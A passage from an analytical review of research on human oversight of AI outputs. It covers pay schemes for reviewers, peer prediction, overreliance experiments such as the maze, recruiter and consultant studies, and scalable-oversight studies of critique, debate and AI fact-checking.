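If the employer pays for every correct output instead, the average cost also rises. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error. At an error rate of 1%, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 0.9 percentage points, so the payment must again exceed $111. But the employer now pays it for nearly every draft, including those the reviewer never checked, and so spends over $100 per draft to get $1 of effort. In principle, the employer could recover the money by charging the reviewer an upfront fee, but the usual models rule out negative pay.

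*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to other pay rules. When pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules might slow this growth, but for any rule based only on the accuracy of the submitted work, the lower bound on the average payment still grows with $\log(1/p)$ for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, and faster for one who does. The result covers random spot checks and pay for agreement with other reviewers.

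An employer may therefore drop checks that are worth doing. If a missed error costs $10,000 and the AI errs in 0.1% of drafts, a $1 check saves the employer and reviewer together $9 on average. But paying the reviewer for accurate output would cost more than $1,000 per draft. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational employer might then delay adopting the AI, use it unsupervised or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

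The same summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In the example with a 1% error rate, suppose all the errors were in one tenth of the drafts, and reviewers could tell which drafts those were. The error rate in that tenth would be 10%, and the bonus for a caught error would fall from $111 to $11.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer makes the AI's answer wrong on a known fraction $\rho$ of tasks and pays a bonus $b$ for each one that the reviewer corrects. In their simplest version, effort $e$ is also the chance of correcting an error, it costs $e^2/2$, and the reviewer doesn't mind risk. The best level of effort is then

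$$e^*=\rho b.$$

With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16 units, the reviewer corrects 80% of errors, and the employer pays an average of 0.64 units per task in bonuses. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the formula, so a better AI doesn't weaken the incentive.

This works only if reviewers cannot spot the planted errors without checking carefully. An employer can alter correct answers, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. Reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier avoids that problem but requires a stock of them. It also teaches reviewers to look for past kinds of error, and a new system may fail in other ways. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it reduced the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% and 70% respectively. They simulated the reviewers with the effort formula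 above, so these savings depend on people responding as the formula predicts.

Two related models include further obstacles. In Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, AI makes all work easier, but it reduces the effort for passable work more than for excellent work. Suppose passable work used to take $10 of effort and excellent work $20, and AI reduces these to $1 and $15. The extra effort for excellent work rises from $10 to $14, so employers must pay more to induce it. They may then replace well-paid, demanding jobs with poorly paid, undemanding ones, even when the demanding jobs create more total value. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is, which also affects where they put their effort.

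### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters by a statistical comparison with other raters' reports, so the buyer never needs the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). For preference labels, it could work as follows:

1. Ana and Ben separately read the same two answers, and each reports whether the left or the right one is better.
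2. The buyer uses Ana's report to forecast Ben's. If careful raters pick the better answer 90% of the time, and the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, they agree 82% of the time. A report of "left" from Ana therefore becomes an 82% forecast that Ben will also report "left".
3. The buyer compares the forecast with what Ben reports and pays Ana using a proper scoring rule, which pays most on average when the forecast uses the true probability. One such rule pays $1 minus the squared error of the forecast.

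If Ben is careful and honest, Ana earns 85 cents on average by doing the same. She earns 65 cents by guessing and 44 cents by reading carefully and then reporting the opposite of what she thinks. Care therefore earns her 20 cents more than guessing, so if she would want $1 for the extra effort, the buyer must multiply the payments by about five. Careful, honest work is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither rater gains by changing behavior alone.

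But there are other equilibria. If Ana and Ben both report "left" every time, each earns 97 cents without reading anything. The buyer also has to know in advance how often careful raters agree.

Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed both problems in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Their scheme rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts how often their reports agree on different items. Agreement on different items can come only from a general habit, such as always choosing the left answer. The calculation requires several items per rater, but it doesn't require knowing in advance how often careful raters agree. In their model, careful and honest work is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays the raters more.

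The table applies the scheme to the same example, with the order of the two answers randomized.

| What the raters do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| One reads carefully, one guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always choose the left answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

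The last row illustrates an objection by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). Raters can see length without effort, and it differs from pair to pair, so choosing by length produces agreement that looks informative. Raters who do this score higher than careful raters and avoid the reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee does not cover this case because they assume that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing. Gao and colleagues show that peer prediction cannot rule out such equilibria when raters can coordinate on signals about the items that take little effort to observe. The raters need not conspire, since each might turn to length independently.

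The problem is worse when the two answers are close in quality. If careful raters pick the generally preferred answer only 60% of the time, they agree with each other on 52% of pairs and score 0.02. The buyer would have to multiply the score by 50 to cover $1 of effort, and would then pay $25 per label if raters all chose the longer answer.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. A trusted evaluator labels a random sample of items, and the buyer pays raters a bonus for matching those labels and a flat rate for all other items. If the evaluator checks 10% of items and is always right, a rater with 90% accuracy is four percentage points more likely to earn a bonus on each item than one who guesses, so the bonus must exceed $25 to cover $1 of effort per item. If choosing the longer answer is right 70% of the time, the careful rater's advantage over someone using that shortcut is only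 two points, and the bonus must exceed $50.

Other raters' behavior makes no difference under this rule, so raters have nothing to coordinate on. Gao and colleagues found that the rule gave stronger guarantees with fewer trusted labels than many schemes that combined spot checks with peer prediction. But it again requires an expert whose opinion can settle the matter, and preference data often lack one.

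Alternatively, the buyer can keep peer prediction but remove the easy signal, here length, from the comparison. If the buyer compares only pairs where the longer answer is on the left, raters who choose by length always pick the left answer. They agree as often across different pairs as on the same pair, so they score zero. When length is unrelated to quality, careful raters still score 0.32. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to raters who copy their labels from a language model. The buyer also collects labels from language models, and scores raters on the agreement that those labels do not explain. This approach detected low-effort cheating in tests on real crowdsourcing datasets. It probably works less well when raters use a model whose answers the buyer cannot reproduce.

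*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2024) extended peer prediction to written reviews. A language model estimates how much one review helps to predict another. In one version, the model first receives a synopsis of the paper under review, so reviewers earn little for points anyone could take from it. On reviews from ICLR, average scores separated human reviews from those generated by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Reviews from newer models may be harder to separate.

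All these replies require the buyer to anticipate which shortcut raters will take. For example, a buyer who corrects for length may still reward raters who all favor a confident tone.

### Reviewers who accept the task and shirk

Pay and tests also affect who takes on the work. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models academic peer review, where reviewers are mostly unpaid and can have AI write a plausible report. A potential reviewer can decline the invitation, accept it and read the paper, or accept it and submit an AI report. Declining gives a payoff of zero. The other payoffs are

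$$\text{work: } R+\psi-c,\qquad \text{shirk: } R+\psi\gamma.$$

$R$ is negative and represents the trouble of accepting a review at all. $\psi$ is the reward for appearing to have reviewed the paper properly, and $c$ is the effort of reading it, which is lower for more conscientious reviewers. The AI's capability, $\gamma$, ranges from 0 to 1 and determines how much of the reward a shirker gets.

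Suppose $R=-3$ and $\psi=5$, and reviewers' effort costs are spread evenly from 0 to 4. With weak AI, shirking is worse than declining, so the half of reviewers whose effort costs less than 2 accept and do the work, and the rest decline. When $\gamma$ reaches 0.6, shirking becomes as good as declining, and above that level the other half accept too and shirk. The share of accepted reviews that involve real effort drops abruptly from 100% to 50%.

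At that point, however, no conscientious reviewer has stopped working. The average falls because shirkers have joined, and the editor loses because the shirkers' reports are noise mixed in with the useful ones. As AI improves further, reviewers who used to work start to shirk. At $\gamma=0.8$, only a quarter of reviewers still read the paper, and at $\gamma=1$ almost none do. An editor who looked only at how often people accept invitations to review would see more people willing to review.

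The editor can use software to detect and discard some AI-written reports. If half the reports involve real effort and the software removes 60% of the others, the share of real reviews rises to 71%. Hakobyan assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection when deciding what to do. If they considered it, the same detection rate would make shirking worse for them than declining to review, even at $\gamma=0.8$, so those who would have shirked would decline instead. The model may therefore understate the value of detection that reviewers know about and believe in.

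Hakobyan also finds that an editor who adds detection should accept more papers. When reviewers read more carefully, authors gain more from polishing their manuscripts, so they spend more effort competing for the same places. A higher acceptance rate compensates them for that effort. This conclusion assumes that the editor's reforms must leave authors no worse off.

The abrupt drop depends on reviewers being unpaid. A paid rater has a reason to accept the task whether or not AI is available, which would make $R$ positive in these formulas. Everyone would then accept from the start, and better AI would gradually reduce the share who do the work. A buyer of labels might therefore see no sudden change in who applies or how quickly raters take the tasks, even as fewer raters read what they are judging.

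## Experiments on how closely people check AI outputs

In theory, people check less when checking takes more work, when missing an error has little consequence for them, or when they expect few errors. Researchers test this by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and changing one of these conditions. Most count how often people accept the wrong advice. This is only indirect evidence of how carefully people check, because someone can check carefully and still miss an error, or reject wrong advice by luck.

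### Mazes and the work of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people on Prolific. Each participant saw a series of mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested an exit for each one. The AI was wrong on one maze in five, which made it about as accurate as people working alone in pilot tests. Participants got feedback during practice rounds but not afterwards, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

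The first experiment (340 people) varied the size of the maze. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions much more often in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Wrong routes passed through a wall, so participants could check a route by following the line instead of solving the maze. On the largest mazes (50 by 50), the highlighted route reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion about sixfold, if the published coefficients are log-odds, as seems likely from their size. That would reduce an acceptance rate of 50% to about 15%.

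The researchers had predicted that highlighting would make no difference on the smallest mazes, since people can solve those easily anyway. The data are too limited to confirm this, although the researchers count it as confirmed. The 95% interval runs from a ninefold reduction in the odds to a fivefold increase.

The form of the explanation also affected how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Another 170 people saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. Their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times those of people who saw the highlighted route, and they did no better than people who saw no route. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in that version, but only 15 people saw it, with three wrong suggestions each.

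These results fit the theory, but they do not show that anyone tried harder, because the researchers measured how often people accepted the advice and not how long they spent checking it. A highlighted route helps people find more errors in the same amount of time, so they would accept less wrong advice even if they spent as long on each maze as before.

Their fourth experiment comes closer to isolating effort, because each of the 114 participants solved some of the largest mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. The larger bonus reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, which would lower an acceptance rate of 50% to 28%. The highlighted route, which half of the participants saw, reduced the odds about twelvefold, replicating the first experiment's result with new people. Each person saw only four wrong suggestions, so both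 estimates are rough.

This experiment involved little money, but also little time. With a 20% error rate, even a perfect check adds only 10 cents per maze to expected earnings under the larger bonus, and 0.2 cents under the smaller one. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, checking a maze is worth at most 30 seconds for the larger bonus and less than a second for the smaller. Yet the highlighted route also helped people reject wrong suggestions in the first experiment, which paid no bonus for accuracy. A model that counts only money would not predict this checking. A few participants enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do the job properly.

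The last experiment measured how much people valued easier checks. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits, and the researchers adjusted the offer until the two seemed equally good. People gave up about 19 more credits (worth roughly two cents on these mazes) for a highlighted route than for written directions.

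### Explanations that people can check

Most explanations in this line of research are less helpful than a highlighted route because they show which words or numbers influenced the AI most. If an AI drafts the business brief on three companies and says it relied mainly on their income statements, the analyst still doesn't know whether an operating margin is right. A link to the exact line of the filing would let the analyst check.

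*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. It compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but seconds to check. A failed check doesn't always show that the answer is wrong. In a maze, for example, a route that crosses a wall is invalid, but another route might still lead to the same exit.

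To support the argument, they sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in all five cases where verification was possible, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both, so the explanation may have added nothing.

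The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, after the results had been published. The tasks also differ. One of the five successes is the maze research, and the other four involve trivia, factual or multiple-choice questions, where people might do well with AI for other reasons. The maze experiments are better evidence on this point because they varied the explanation while keeping the task the same.

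Explanations that people cannot check may also do harm. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted the AI more when it gave an explanation, whatever the explanation's quality. The maze experiments showed no sign of this, since people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with written directions as with no explanation.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A better AI gives people less reason to check its work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how people respond by hiring 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each and select candidates for their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. The recruiters received their normal hourly rate, $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

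Some recruiters worked without AI. The others saw AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time, and their instructions stated the figure. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 without feedback. The software recorded how long they spent on each application and how often they clicked to open a section.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions |
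|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 s | 8.1 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30.2 s | 8.7 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 18.8 s | 8.2 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 s | 8.1 | 84.8% |

The figures for the AI groups add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average without AI. The only clear difference in effort is that recruiters with the worst AI spent ten seconds longer than those without AI. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those without it, although the paper's title suggests that good AI makes people less attentive.

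It isn't clear what these recruiters did with the extra time. The number of clicks barely changed, so they probably didn't open much more of each application. They may have thought harder about the same information, or spent the time deciding what to do when they disagreed with the AI. None of the recruiters was short of time, since 44 applications at 20 seconds each take about 15 minutes and Dell'Acqua had hired them for an hour.

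The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-percentage-point gap between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. On that scale, the group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06 in two versions of the analysis. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

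Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". This praise may have influenced them more than the ten-point difference in accuracy did. Either would be an effect of apparent quality, but a company that wanted to keep its reviewers alert would need to know whether the wording or the number was responsible.

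Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters followed the 75%-accurate AI on only 53% of applications. This figure is also hard to interpret, because a recruiter who ignored the AI completely should still agree with it about 61% of the time if the recruiter's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated. Either some recruiters reacted against the advice, or the measure counts something other than simple agreement.

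Recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate were right on only 74% of applications, because they overruled it too often when it was correct. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. People's judgments also introduced errors, although the simplest theory of checking assumes that a check can only remove them. A measure that treats every disagreement with the AI as healthy vigilance would therefore be misleading.

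### Consultants who finished sooner

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, reports a later and larger field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of the consultants did a task that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. These consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

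Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who used GPT-4 after a short training in how to prompt it. Both AI groups took less time than the group without AI. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so a current one might solve the same case. It is still unclear what people do when a capable assistant gets something wrong.

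The consultants could have produced this result without checking any less, although people often cite it as proof that they stopped checking. Suppose a consultant without AI spends 35 minutes studying the evidence and 25 minutes writing the recommendation. A second consultant also studies the evidence for 35 minutes but needs only 10 minutes to edit an AI draft. This consultant finishes 15 minutes sooner and may still be persuaded by the draft to choose the wrong brand. A third consultant studies the evidence for 10 minutes and spends 35 minutes editing an AI draft. The second and third consultants take equally long and make the same mistake, but only the third has cut back on checking.

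Even if the consultants did check less, the result doesn't show why. Lijo notes that the theory of over-trust compares an AI user who underestimates the error rate with one who knows it, whereas this experiment compared AI users with people who had no AI. The training result is consistent with over-trust, since a lesson in prompting could make people more confident in the output, but the lesson could also have led them to put more of the task through GPT-4 and read less of the evidence themselves. A record of which documents each consultant opened, and for how long, would help distinguish these explanations.

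### Errors that seldom appear

As AI systems improve, people who check their outputs will come across errors less often. The best-known evidence on rare errors long predates today's AI and comes from visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

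The share of all images in which people missed a tool still fell, from 3.5% to 1.6% to 0.3%. In Lijo's model, people relax their checking just enough that the share of all drafts sent out with an error stays constant, until errors are so rare that people stop checking. Participants in this experiment relaxed less than that. But they looked at each picture for a few seconds, and nobody had specified how bad a miss would be, so the comparison is only suggestive.

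Psychologists then disagreed about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people who have answered "no" hundreds of times press the key before they finish looking, and often notice their mistake a moment later. When they let people correct the previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. If hasty key presses were the whole explanation, letting people correct their answers would solve the problem.

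Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching complicated images that resembled X-rays of luggage still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) had found that when targets were rare in such images, people became less willing to report one, though they could still tell targets from other objects just as well. Several attempts to change this failed, but short periods of retraining with full feedback, in which targets were common, helped people keep finding targets afterwards.

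The basic effect has replicated well, and hasty key presses explain it in some tasks but not in others. They are unlikely to explain much in the review of a business brief, because an analyst who approves the brief without opening a filing has skipped the check rather than pressed a key too soon. The retraining result is more relevant because it suggests that planted errors could keep reviewers alert even without a bonus for finding them.

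None of the experiments on AI advice described here used errors this rare. The recruiters' AI was wrong on 15% or 25% of applications in the two main conditions, and the maze AI was wrong on 20% of mazes. Rare errors take a long time to study. At an error rate of 1%, researchers need about 5,000 reviews to observe how people handle 50 errors, which is 2,500 hours of work if each review takes half an hour.

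### Accepting a chatbot's answer

The newest experiments let people decide whether to ask an AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, preprint, January 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

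People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that their accuracy was about 31% when the chatbot was wrong, which implies about 46% for people without AI and about 71% when the chatbot was right.

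These averages include questions on which people never asked the chatbot. If people asked it on 55% of questions and did as well on the rest as people without AI, they would have been right about 91% of the time when they asked the accurate chatbot and 19% when they asked the faulty one. That would mean people adopted most of the answers they asked for, right or wrong. The calculation is rough because people probably ask for help with the questions they find hardest.

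Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person deliberately hands over one part of a task and keeps control of the rest. Using the chatbot made people more confident, even after wrong answers.

But we cannot tell from the accuracy figures alone whether participants surrendered their judgment or made a reasonable bet. Someone who expects to get half of the puzzles right alone, and expects a chatbot to get 90% right, does well to accept its answers. The hidden instructions made that expectation false, but participants could not have known this in advance. Many of these puzzles do have answers that are easy to check, though. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20, not the $1.10 stated in the puzzle. If people accept wrong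 answers even to questions like this, making answers easy to check may not be enough to get people to check them. Shaw and Nave did not vary how hard the answers were to check, so their experiments do not test this directly.

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot, and half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. An accurate chatbot made up for some of the accuracy lost to the time limit, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without the limit.

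In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they were right. Pay and feedback improved accuracy and may have weakened the tendency to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers, but they did not remove it. Because these participants received both, the experiment cannot separate the effect of pay, which makes mistakes more costly, from the effect of feedback, which reveals that the chatbot is sometimes wrong.

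People were more likely to adopt the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), or enjoyed hard thinking less. The link with intelligence suggests that ability explains part of the result, since people who cannot solve a puzzle are less likely to notice a wrong solution. The pattern replicated across all three experiments, but the same researchers ran them all with similar puzzles.

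Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge the nutritional content of meals from photographs. Some participants had to take an extra step, such as waiting before they saw the AI's explanation. These participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but also fewer of its right ones. The extra step seems to have made them more skeptical in general, but not much better at recognizing which suggestions were wrong. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions.

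### From short tasks to long reports

Mazes are convenient for experiments because anyone can check them and the answer is certain. Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a task closer to checking a document. Participants answered questions about a Wikipedia passage of one or five paragraphs, with suggestions from an AI, and some saw the relevant words highlighted. The researchers expected highlighting to help more with the longer passage. They saw no large effect, stopped two studies early and did not report the estimates.

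The researchers suspect that five paragraphs were too easy. In the longer condition without highlighting, 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the clearest evidence on the effort of checking comes from a task the researchers adopted after documents had failed to show the effect. Someone checking a long report can also skim it for keywords, which may locate the sentence about a company's operating margin without revealing that the margin was computed from the wrong line.

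Each maze, application or puzzle also required only one decision, and a full check took seconds or minutes. A reader of a 20-page report must choose which of perhaps a hundred claims to check, and may check ten carefully and the others not at all. Measuring whether people accept a single wrong answer cannot show how well they make that choice. Researchers would have to record which claims people checked and whether those were the ones most likely to be wrong.

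The stakes were also small. Raising a bonus from one cent to 50 cents changed how often people accepted wrong advice, but 50 cents matters far less than an error that wastes ten hours of a client's time. Larger stakes could make people much more careful, or the effect could level off once they are checking as well as they can. The participants in the maze studies were crowdworkers who might never work for the same researchers again. The recruiters and consultants were professionals, but the recruiters had been hired for a single hour, and neither group was affected by the consequences of its recommendations.

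In all of these experiments except the visual searches, people gave their own answer and could use an AI's advice. A rater comparing two AI answers has a different job, because there may be no advice to accept and no single right answer. Raters may also do this work for weeks, which gives them time to learn how often errors occur and whether anyone notices when they miss one.

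## Scalable oversight: experiments that give human raters AI help

Research on scalable oversight tests whether raters judge long or technical outputs better with help from other AI models. In critique, a model lists possible flaws in the output. In debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts. In AI fact-checking, a model looks up evidence for each claim. Accurate verdicts don't prove that the rater checked the output, because a rater who copies a good assistant will also be right most of the time.

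### What the help leaves to the judge

| Help | What the judge reads | What the AI has already done | What the judge must still check | If the judge accepts it unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | The output and a list of alleged flaws | Searched for errors | Whether each flaw is real, and whether the list misses any | The verdict repeats the critic's misses and false alarms |
| Debate | Two opposing arguments | Made a case for each side | Which argument holds up | The assistants disagree, so the judge must guess or go by prior belief |
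| Fact-checking | Claims, sources and quotes, often with a verdict | Searched the web and picked evidence | Whether the sources are reliable and support the verdict | The verdict is exactly as accurate as the AI's |

Suppose a critic reports that the business brief computes one company's operating margin from net income. The analyst can quickly confirm this in the filing, but would still have to check the other eight figures to find out whether the critic missed anything.

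*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to set up the problem, in which the judge has the right values but is less capable than the AI. Debate is supposed to help this judge because true arguments should be easier to defend than false ones. This setup doesn't cover a judge who could follow the argument but doesn't read it closely, and better arguments will not solve that problem.

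Help can also give a judge a good reason to check less. If a critic finds errors and someone fixes them before the analyst sees the draft, the effect in Lijo's model is the same as that of a better AI system. A careful analyst spends less time checking, and about as many errors can escape as before.

AI help might make checking easier, so that people find more errors, or it might replace their checking. The time people spend is a poor guide to which has happened, because someone with a good tool can check better in fewer minutes, and someone who reads a long AI explanation and then agrees with it can take longer. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on this research at Google DeepMind, recommends looking separately at cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. People who copy the assistant will do better than unassisted raters when it is right and worse when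 it is wrong. People who use it to help them check should do better when it is right and no worse when it is wrong.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The participants came from Prolific and had no special training in fact-checking.

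The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotes, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The researchers first tested the division of work described earlier, in which the AI rates the sentences it is confident about and people rate the rest without help. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the majority vote alone. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new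 ones. These raters never saw the AI's opinion, so deference to it cannot explain the gain.

Jain and colleagues then formed ten groups of about 72 raters from the same pool, spreading those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across them. One group worked without help, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's work. The table gives the average rater's accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups.

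| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, which suggests that they partly relied on the AI's judgment instead of their own. Raters who saw only the evidence gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong, which suggests that the evidence made checking easier. The quotes may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

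The evidence-only group was the only one clearly more accurate overall than unassisted raters (p = 0.023). This result is weaker than it looks because the experiment tested nine kinds of help. Even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong.

The debate group saw two complete outputs from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, which is not clearly different from the rate for raters who had no help. They did no worse when the AI's usual verdict was wrong and no better when it was right. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help. The AI also wasn't trained to argue both sides, and neither side could reply to the other, so this is weak evidence about debate in general.

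Every kind of help made raters slower. Raters who saw only search results took the longest, perhaps because they had to read through the results without guidance. Raters who saw selected quotes also took much longer than unassisted raters, and Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters visited more of the linked websites.

### Bonuses and practice

Some groups in the same study could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus made raters slower, but it did not clearly raise overall accuracy with or without AI help. It also did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts from following the AI when it was wrong. The clearest benefit was for unassisted raters, whose accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049).

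The pass mark may have been too high to motivate people. A rater who judged 36 sentences (about the average in the main experiment) with 70% accuracy would earn the bonus only about one time in nine. Raters who understood this had little reason to try harder. The result is therefore consistent with the theory that paying raters can make them check more carefully, but it also suggests that extra time does little to improve accuracy on hard sentences.

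Jain and colleagues opened the evidence-only version to all previous participants to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. These votes, combined with the AI's confident verdicts, were 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the earlier votes without help. The researchers credit the evidence for the improvement but acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

Their last round of experiments suggests that practice was the more important cause. Unassisted raters were now right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% and close to the 75.1% that individual raters had reached with the evidence. This time, groups with and without the evidence worked at the same time. Combining their majority votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.5% accuracy with the evidence and 90.3% without it. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy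 on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A company that tests an assistant on raters with little practice may therefore overestimate how much it will help experienced ones. Beginners may have learned from the assistant where to look, or used it to get sources that they later learned to find themselves.

### Answering when you know, and deferring when you don't

In an influential early test of scalable oversight, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a chatbot without a fixed procedure. They found that people with the chatbot's help did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

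Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people whose final answer was right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people whose final answer was wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages, so they don't seem to have succeeded by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

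A simple example shows why this strategy works. Suppose a person knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Alone, they get 62.5% right. A model gets 65% right, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they get 82.5% right, beating both the model and their own unaided score without evaluating any arguments.

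But if the questions are so hard that the person knows only 5% of the answers, the same strategy gives 66.8%, and the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the other 95%. Scalable oversight is supposed to handle this situation.

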